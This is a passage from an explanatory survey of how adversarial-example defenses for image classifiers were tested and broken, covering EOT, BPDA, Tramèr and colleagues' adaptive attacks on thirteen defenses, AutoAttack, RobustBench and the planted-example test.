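The attacker does not have to visit all 12,528 patterns, because a random sample is enough to estimate an average. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for an image that does well on average over the defense's random choices $t$, drawn from their distribution $T$. It rests on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

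$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, L(c(t(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x L(c(t(x)), y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(c(t_i(x)), y)$$

At every step, the attacker draws $k$ new patterns, computes a gradient for each and moves in the average direction. For one pixel, four draws might give gradients of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Their signs differ, but their average is 0.15, so the attacker brightens the pixel. Because the patterns keep changing, the image cannot overfit to a fixed set, which Athalye and colleagues think happened in the 21-pattern attack.

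The attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a bound of 0.031, and the classifier gave every image the attacker's chosen label. The scoring favored the defense, because an attack on an image counted as a success only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten trials, each with new random choices.

### Stochastic activation pruning and its erratum

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) placed the randomness inside the network. An activation is the number that a unit in one layer passes on to the next. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) sets some of these to zero at random and scales up the rest, so that large activations usually survive and small ones often do not. In a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the defense makes $r$ draws with replacement. Unit $j$ has probability $p_j$ of being picked in each draw and $q_j$ of being picked at least once:

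$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r, \qquad \hat h_j = \begin{cases} h_j / q_j & \text{if picked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a layer of three units with activations 6, 3 and 1, the units survive three draws with probabilities of about 94%, 66% and 27%. If the smallest one survives, its value rises from 1 to 3.7, which makes up for the times it is dropped. With six draws, the probabilities rise to about 99.6%, 88% and 47%, so the defense interferes much less.

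SAP's developers had tested it with a single gradient step, which is a poor test of a randomised network because the step fits only one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten draws and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Two years later, Carlini and Guneet Dhillon, one of SAP's developers, withdrew the evidence for that result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). They explain that SAP is meant to average its outputs over many passes through the network, but Carlini's copy made only one. To reach the published accuracy of about 83% on ordinary images, he had to make twice as many draws as the developers prescribed, which weakened the defense he attacked.

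When Dhillon and Carlini corrected the number of draws and averaged over 100 passes, the 2018 attack no longer worked. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time at a bound of 0.031. SAP kept the accuracy its developers had reported.

They then made adversarial images on the same network without SAP and tested them on the defended version. This attack succeeded 70% of the time, although it made no use of the defense. The undefended network's gradients were evidently better for the attack than the defended network's. This is because SAP keeps each unit with probability $q_j$ and divides the value of a kept unit by $q_j$, so on average the unit passes on exactly what it would without SAP.

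Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA, with the undefended network as the substitute. They ran the input forwards through SAP, with its random pruning, and computed the gradient as if there were no pruning. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. They caution that BPDA often makes an attack weaker, because its gradient is deliberately inaccurate.

The 2018 verdict on SAP was right, but the published evidence for it was wrong for two years. An attack's score doesn't show whether it broke the real defense or a faulty copy. Dhillon and Carlini say that the need for a different number of draws should have been the clue. They found the error only because both teams had released their code.

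### Long loops: PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both assume that adversarial images fall outside the distribution of images a model normally receives. Each uses a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to replace a suspicious input with a more typical one before classification.

PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, searches near the input for an image to which its generative model assigns a higher probability. The search is a long chain of computations, and its developers dismissed an attack on the whole system because gradients would vanish along the chain and would take too much computation. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the chain's gradient instead of differentiating through it, and accuracy fell to 9%.

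Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. To classify an input $x$, it looks for the $z$ whose image is closest to $x$ and classifies that image:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2, \qquad \text{label} = c(G(z^*))$$

The search for $z^*$ uses many steps of gradient descent, so an attacker who differentiates through all of them runs into vanishing or exploding gradients. The developers had tried this with Carlini and Wagner's unbounded attack, and the attack fooled the strongest version of the defense less than 5% of the time.

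Reparameterisation avoids the loop by changing what the attacker searches over. Suppose the defense does not change the outputs of a differentiable function $h$, so that $d(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then writes the adversarial image as $h(z)$ and adjusts $z$ rather than the pixels. Since the defense has no effect on $h(z)$, the attacker can compute the gradient without it.

For Defense-GAN, the natural choice for $h$ is the generator. An image that $G$ has already produced is its own closest match, so a perfect search would return it unchanged. The attacker minimises

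$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c_0 \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

which has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's attack on the detectors, with $G(z)$ as the altered image and $c_0$ as the constant. Each gradient passes through the generator only once. After 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, Athalye and colleagues had an adversarial version of every digit. The average distance from the original was about 1.4 times what it took to fool an undefended classifier.

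These images would have defeated a perfect Defense-GAN. The real one withstood them because its search is approximate and moved the images away from the exact points where they were adversarial. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 55%, the one partial break among the seven. The generator could itself produce adversarial examples, so the defense's central idea had failed, and part of its protection came from the inaccuracy of its search. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues suggested Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for others to finish.

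### Five warning signs

Obfuscated gradients often leave traces in a defense's test results, because they make a strong attack do worse than a weaker one. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, each of them a result that should not occur when the gradients are sound:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An attack that can correct its course at every step should do at least as well as one that cannot.
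2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, despite using less information about the model.
3. Attacks without any limit on the perturbation fail on some images. With no limit, the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack found none.
5. A larger perturbation bound does not make the attack more successful, even though the larger box contains everything in the smaller one.

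Several of these signs had appeared in the developers' own tests. Images made on a different, adversarially trained network had reduced thermometer encoding to 67% accuracy, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. Unlimited attacks had mostly failed on Defense-GAN and had failed entirely on LID. The one-step attack on random resizing had reduced accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 62.9% for the iterative attack. That comparison is less reliable because the one-step attack changed pixels by up to 10 brightness levels, while the iterative one looked for the smallest change that would work.

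A defense that shows one of these signs needs to be tested with a better attack before anyone believes its score. Researchers soon also claimed that if a defense showed none of the five signs, its robustness must be real. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list this way. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

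Popovic and colleagues needed only one counterexample and chose Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much noise to use during adversarial training. According to its developers, it showed none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with a bound of 4 brightness levels. With adversarial training but no noise, its accuracy under PGD was 50.94%. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.60%. But when they gave PGD the average gradient from 25 random draws at each step, as EOT prescribes, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the network was less robust with the noise than without it.

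In all sixteen combinations of network, bound and noise type tested, the noisy network was more accurate than its noise-free baseline under ordinary PGD but less accurate under PGD with EOT. The differences were much smaller with a transformer, a different kind of network. At the same bound, the baseline's accuracy was 27.24%, while one noisy version's fell from 31.07% under ordinary PGD to 25.90% under PGD with EOT.

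Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' report that the defense had passed the five checks, and did not report rerunning them on their own networks. Their experiments show that the defense's noise still protected these networks mainly by spoiling the attacker's gradients, but they do not show any single network passing all five checks and then failing. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks for randomised defenses, and warn that even the longer list may miss some obfuscated gradients.

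## Thirteen defenses already tested adaptively, 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses whose creators tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attributed the rise partly to guidelines such as those Carlini and colleagues published in 2019.

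They then circumvented all thirteen defenses they had selected, using existing techniques. Athalye and colleagues had needed new ones in 2018. The defenses' developers had the right tools but had used them badly, so the label "adaptive" is little evidence that a test was strong.

### Selection, disclosure and results

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and that each illustrated a distinct idea. When two defenses seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break. But the sample was not random, so their success against all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defenses fail.

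Before publishing, the researchers contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and one did not respond.

Tramèr himself reports that three of the thirteen papers, those on the sparse Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss and EMPIR, contained no explicit adaptive test. Percentages in the table are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031 unless otherwise noted.

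| Defense | How it works | Earlier result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50%, with adversarial training | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Flags images whose logits shift under noise | Detected 71.4% of attacks | Detected none |
| Generative classifier | Uses a generative model to score each label | Standard attacks did badly | Attack succeeded 100% of the time |
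| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image first | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 changed pixels fooled it |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains with a different loss function | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their predictions | 48% at a bound of 0.01 | 0% |
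| EMPIR | Takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at a bound of 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part of a recording and the whole | Even unlimited attacks sometimes failed | 100% success, with 12% more distortion than without the defense |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50%, with adversarial training | 32% |
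| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one robust detector per label | 30% and 55%, in two versions | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tests how an image reacts to noise and to an attack | Two attacks succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time at a bound of 0.1 | 0%, with no attacks detected |

Later summaries have oversimplified these results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that all thirteen defenses could be broken with similar strategies, whereas Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Accuracy also did not collapse in every case. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but the underlying network kept 42.5% without the defense, so the blending added almost nothing.

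When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's pixel deletion and attacked only the classifier behind it, they could not get the classifier's accuracy below 10%, even in a version without adversarial training. They found this remarkable and concluded that training on damaged and reconstructed images may make a network somewhat more robust.

### How the original tests went wrong

Some developers attacked only part of their defense. For the sparse Fourier transform defense, they made adversarial images for an unprotected classifier and showed that compressing these images restored the correct label. They never looked for images that would still fool the classifier after compression. Every step of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack needed to change about as many pixels as it did on an undefended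 network. The developers had claimed over 75% accuracy after 55 pixel changes, which was already implausible because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently.

ME-Net's developers took BPDA from earlier work but left out the averaging that a randomised defense calls for. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, which reduced accuracy from 35% to 15% without adversarial training and from 50% to 32% with it. Mixup inference's developers averaged at the wrong stage, running several attacks that each ignored the defense and then averaging the finished perturbations. An appendix to their paper described the better method, averaging gradients during the attack, but their code did not use it.

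Other attacks stopped too early. The ensemble diversity paper used many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three random restarts to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0%.

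The defense based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5, which was a sign that the attack was failing. A bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier with ten labels can get more than about a tenth of them right. The developers misread the result and took the downward slope of the curve as evidence that they were not hiding gradients. The attack had failed because the implementation took logarithms and exponentials that cancel out mathematically but lose precision on a computer.

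A subtler flaw lies in the loss function. Obfuscated gradients prevent an attack from reaching the highest loss, but with what Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss, an attack can reach it and still fail. They found one in asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense whose developers otherwise "seemed to have done everything right". In one version, each label $i$ has a detector that gives the image a score $h_i(x)$, and the label with the highest score wins. For an image with correct label $y$, the developers' attack maximised

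$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the correct label, "cat", scores 4 and "dog" scores 1. If the attack raises both scores by 5, the loss climbs from 1 to 6, but "cat" still wins by 9 to 6. The attack has used up some of its permitted perturbation and gained nothing. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target label $t$ and maximised its lead instead:

$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

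In the same example, this loss stays at −3 when both scores rise together and becomes positive only when the score for "dog" is higher. Once the target label's score was slightly ahead, the attack raised it further so that the defense would not reject the image for low confidence. Trying each wrong label in turn reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point, which is partly why Tramèr and colleagues thought the remaining accuracy was mostly real.

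An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Against EMPIR, where three networks vote, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities. They knew this did not match a majority vote but tried it because it was easy, and accuracy fell to 1.5%.

Weak attacks also made adversarial training less effective, as they had with thermometer encoding. Several developers claimed that combining their defense with adversarial training was stronger than using either alone. But ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone.

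Tramèr and colleagues mainly improved on earlier attacks by simplifying them. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposed a detector that rejects an image if noise changes the network's prediction, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. The paper tested this detector with an attack on the sum of four losses, which are hard to raise together. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the network labelled with high confidence, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks.

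### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy gradients. Most networks pass each layer's outputs through a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) instead keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version in which $k$ was a tenth of the layer's size.

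Suppose four units produce 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 0.4, and $k$ is 2, so only the first two values are kept. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.2, the third unit replaces the second, and the next layer receives a quite different input. Such switches in one layer cause more in the next, so the network's output jumps about as the image changes.

Xiao and colleagues knew about BPDA, but could not think of a smooth substitute for k-WTA. They argued that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer and defeat the attack. In their tests on CIFAR-10, k-WTA raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 13.1% without adversarial training, and from 43.6% to 50.7% with it. (Tramèr and colleagues give the last figure as 50.0%.)

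They also looked for one of the warning signs from 2018, black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones, and did not find it. For their black-box attacks, they made adversarial images on another network and tested them on the defended one. The adversarially trained version still classified 73.4% of them correctly. They called transfer from an independently trained copy the strongest black-box attack.

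Tramèr and colleagues disagreed. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they start training from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy. The team suspected that an attacker who queried the defended network itself would do much better.

First they ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They then plotted the loss while moving an image very slightly in a random direction. The loss stayed nearly flat, jumped, and stayed nearly flat again. A gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau, so the attacker can't use it to predict where the next jump leads.

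The solution was to measure how the loss changes over a wider area. Suppose a pixel is at 0.50, and the loss falls slightly as the pixel gets brighter. PGD follows the local gradient to increase the loss, so it would darken the pixel. But if the loss is 1.4 at 0.53 and 0.8 at 0.47, the attacker should brighten it. At each of 100 steps, the final attack by Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations of the image to estimate which direction increased the loss on average. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it, so adding k-WTA had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides on its own.

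They are unclear about how they computed the average. Their text proposes comparing the loss at different points, as in the example, which needs only black-box access. Their formula instead averages white-box gradients:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j} \left[\nabla_x L(x + \delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x - \delta_j)\right]$$

where each $\delta_j$ is a random perturbation. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the attack in the second way and adds that Tramèr and colleagues suggested a black-box attack with queries but never tried one. On either reading the defense failed, but it is uncertain how much access the attacker needs.

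### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial images are fragile. If someone adds random noise to such an image, the logits tend to shift back towards the correct label. Let $m_i(x)$ be the predicted label's lead over another label $i$, which is the difference between their logits, and let $\delta$ be the noise. Leaving out a rescaling step, the detector computes

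$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\, m_i(x+\delta)$$

and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any $i$. This is the lead in the image as received minus the average lead under noise, or the amount of lead that the label loses to noise.

Noise might cut the lead for an ordinary photograph from 8 to 7, a loss of 1. PGD pushes the wrong label as far ahead as it can, so noise might cut its lead from 30 to 12, a loss of 18. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its label might lead by only 0.5 and trail by 6 under noise, a loss of 6.5. A threshold of 3 would catch both attacks.

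Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99.1% of standard PGD images on their largest CIFAR-10 network. They also simulated an attacker who knew about the defense, with the method Carlini and Wagner had used against the dropout detector in 2017. This attack computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of the attack images, with a 4.5% false alarm rate. Differentiating through the statistical test had produced a weaker attack. They claimed that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

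The borrowed attack suited the dropout defense, whose detector measured only how much the predictions varied. Averaging over noise makes the wrong label's lead more stable, but PGD still pushes the lead in the noise-free image as high as it can. If noise reduces that lead from 40 to 30, the wrong label wins comfortably, but the detector still catches the image from the drop of 10.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they needed an image with an ordinary lead and an ordinary resistance to noise. The easiest way to get one was to copy the logits of a real photograph. They picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

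$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise, which needs more computation, caught 10% because it needed looser thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. When Tramèr and colleagues added averaging over noise to the new objective, detection fell to 0%, below the false alarm rate on ordinary photographs. Hossein Hosseini and colleagues had independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

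The attack's success may depend on which classifier the detector is used with. Earlier work had found it hard to make an adversarially trained network give one image the same logits as another. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected logit matching to fail if the detector were used with such a network, but they did not test this.

### Whether adaptive attacks need a human

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defense. Their evidence was the variety of attacks they had needed and the limits of AutoAttack, then the leading automatic suite. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-made attacks broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as the detectors.

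They added an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any proposed attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. This is a good argument against trusting any fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out a program that examines each defense and adapts its attack. Their results gave some reason to try writing one, since known techniques had been enough to beat all thirteen defenses.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program that searches for adaptive attacks. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or using BPDA to replace their gradients. Then it tries combinations of attack methods, settings and loss functions on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter and tests those on more images. After finding the best attack, it searches for another to use on the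 images where the first one failed. The methods it tries include old, weak attacks, because a detector sometimes misses an image because the attack was weak.

Against ten of the 24 defenses, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or slightly better against the rest. So part of the tailoring could be automated within a year of Tramèr's claim. But the program only combined parts that people had invented, and Yao and colleagues conceded that fully automated methods still could not find truly new attacks. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) still repeated the advice to design attacks by hand. AI agents that write their own attack code came later.

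### Testing the attack itself

If calling an attack "adaptive" doesn't show how strong it is, testers need another way to measure its strength. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues suggested planting an adversarial example in the defended network and checking whether the attack finds it.

The tester takes a test image and samples many altered versions, some well inside the perturbation bound and some exactly on it. The tester then replaces only the network's last layer with a new one trained to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every sampled image on the bound is an adversarial example for the new network. The tester then runs the original attack on this network. If the attack finds no adversarial examples, it was too weak to support a claim of robustness for the original network. A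 random search with about the same number of tries shows whether the examples were too easy to find.

Detectors need a second version of the test, because an attack might pass the first by ignoring a detector that rarely flags images. In the second version, the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses of their own choosing, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed it. A failed test means only that a defense's developers had not shown it to be strong, not that it is weak. But other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defenses. Zimmermann and colleagues looked more closely at the remaining two, found serious problems in how their developers had tested them, and broke both.

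## Standard attack suites and the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense

Tramèr and colleagues thought that every defense needed an adaptive attack designed by hand. If so, each result depends on who carries out the attack, and defenses tested by different people are hard to compare. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a suite called AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defense, and the tester chooses no settings.

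### Four attacks with fixed settings

PGD works badly if the tester picks the wrong step size. AutoAttack uses a version called Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation bound and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

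AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two different loss functions. The first is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability of the correct label. It fails when a network's logits are very large, which is why defensive distillation had looked strong. The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

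Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 8, 5 and 2, and the correct label has the 8, the loss is $-3/6 = -0.5$. If a defense multiplies every logit by 100, its decisions stay the same, and the loss is still $-300/600 = -0.5$. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

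The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it can work where gradients are useless. On deterministic networks, each run of the first three attacks takes 100 steps, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. For randomised defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step, as EOT prescribes. They dropped FAB because its images lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a little randomness makes them fail.

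Croce and Hein re-scored 49 deterministic models and nine randomised ones, taken from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. All nine randomised models also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. The largest fall was on MNIST, where one defense went from 64.25% to zero.

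Three of the CIFAR-10 networks show how much the component attacks can differ. The figures are percent accuracy at a bound of about 0.031.

| Defense | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
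| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

FAB left k-Winners-Take-All with 79.28% accuracy, the same as on ordinary images. Square Attack did best even though it uses no gradients, and a gradient-free attack beating gradient-based ones is one of the warning signs from 2018. AutoAttack left the network with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense left it with 0.16%.

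### Combining attacks image by image

AutoAttack combines its four attacks as Carlini and colleagues had recommended in 2019, counting an image as broken if any of them fools the network on it. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | fooled | fooled | correct | correct | 50% |
| Attack B | correct | correct | fooled | fooled | 50% |
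| Either attack | fooled | fooled | fooled | fooled | 0% |

If both attacks had fooled images 1 and 2 instead, the combined accuracy would have been 50%. Each attack leaves 50% on its own in either case, so the tester has to keep the result for each image. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, write the rule as

$$Q(\mathbb{A}, \pi) = \max_{i} \, Q(A_i, \pi)$$

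where $Q(A_i, \pi)$ is 1 if attack $A_i$ fools the network on image $\pi$ and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate of the whole suite $\mathbb{A}$ is the average of $Q(\mathbb{A}, \pi)$ over all images.

In Croce and Hein's main results, accuracy under the combined attacks was always less than four points below accuracy under the best single attack. AutoAttack benefited more from the variety of its attacks, because nearly every defense that resisted one of the four failed against another.

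### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers on a public leaderboard by their accuracy under a common test, AutoAttack. All classifiers in a ranking face the same perturbation bound. In the $\ell_\infty$ rankings, the bound is 8 of the 256 brightness levels (written 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 4/255 for ImageNet. The maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures.

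They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs
- those that make random choices when they classify an image
- those that run an optimisation loop when they classify an image, as Defense-GAN does

These match the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable against such defenses, so AutoAttack could greatly overestimate their robustness. They concede that the rules may bias the ranking and say they will drop them once a reliable test exists. Readers therefore can't judge a defense's strength from its absence from the leaderboard.

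The leaderboard lists each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. AutoAttack flags its own results when they look unreliable, and the maintainers then try adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same. For the CIFAR-10 leader in 2021, the two accuracies were 66.58% and 66.56%. When *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) compared its defense with the leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 entry had reached 73.71%. That is about seven points in three years, which is slow compared with the gains claimed for many defenses that were later broken.

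Even these scores are only upper limits on the true accuracy. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an attack suite automatically by repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per step. They built two suites this way, each using a single network, and ran them unchanged on 45 of the leading RobustBench defenses. They found a lower accuracy than previously reported for 29 of them.

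A defense can also do well on a fixed test without being robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a small extra network in front, which looks harmless because it is fully differentiable. A randomised ensemble of adversarially trained versions kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Its AutoAttack score was about 17 points above the 2024 leader's, though the rule against randomness made it ineligible. The paper presents this as a lesson in testing, not as a defense, and still describes automatic evaluation as a useful baseline.

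### Planting an adversarial example

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defense, even when they don't suit it. The planted-example test by Zimmermann and colleagues checks whether an attack suits a particular defense by running it on altered copies of the network that are guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the bound. The attack has to find one for 95% of the images to pass. The test would have flagged eleven of the thirteen weak evaluations they examined.

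They compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. In the same way, a reader should be able to reject a robustness claim because the attack used to test it was too weak, without first breaking the defense.

For one defense, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the altered networks. Zimmermann and colleagues then read the code and found that the network kept updating some of its internal statistics during the attack, which changed its behavior. When they froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time. The same attack cut the accuracy of the unaltered defense from 60.15% to 1% or less.

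The other previously unbroken defense that failed was a detector by Yang and colleagues, who had tested it with an attack that didn't account for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the internal features of an ordinary image, which reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two of the thirteen weak evaluations. One was of EMPIR, the defense in which three networks vote. Its developers had used a sound attack but set it to push each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label. If the network had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake. The altered networks in the test classify every original image correctly, so the test couldn't detect this error. In the other case, random search was enough to find more than 75% of the planted examples.

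The tester can make the examples harder to find by leaving less room for them inside the bound, but if the test is too hard, a good attack may fail it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then does almost as well, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack is strong. Four attacks that had broken the defenses they targeted failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. The basic version works only for networks with a simple last layer, so developers of unusual defenses have to build their own version of the test.

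### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind proposed a defense that needed no adversarial training. They wanted to make a network's vision more like a person's. Human eyes constantly make tiny movements, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of a scene, whereas an ordinary classifier receives one fixed image.

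The defense combines three ideas. First, it makes four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. Then it scales the copies back to the same size and stacks them, and the network classifies the stack as a single input.

Second, the defense takes a prediction from every layer of the network, not only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car, the middle layers' predictions mostly remain dog. Attacks on the early or middle layers likewise had little effect on the other layers' predictions. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at once.

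The third idea, CrossMax, is a way to combine these predictions. The usual method is to average the logits, but then an attacker can win by making a single predictor extremely confident. CrossMax limits what one predictor can do:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each label's resulting scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives that label.
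3. For each label, take the median score across the predictors, or the third-highest when the predictors are layers of one network.

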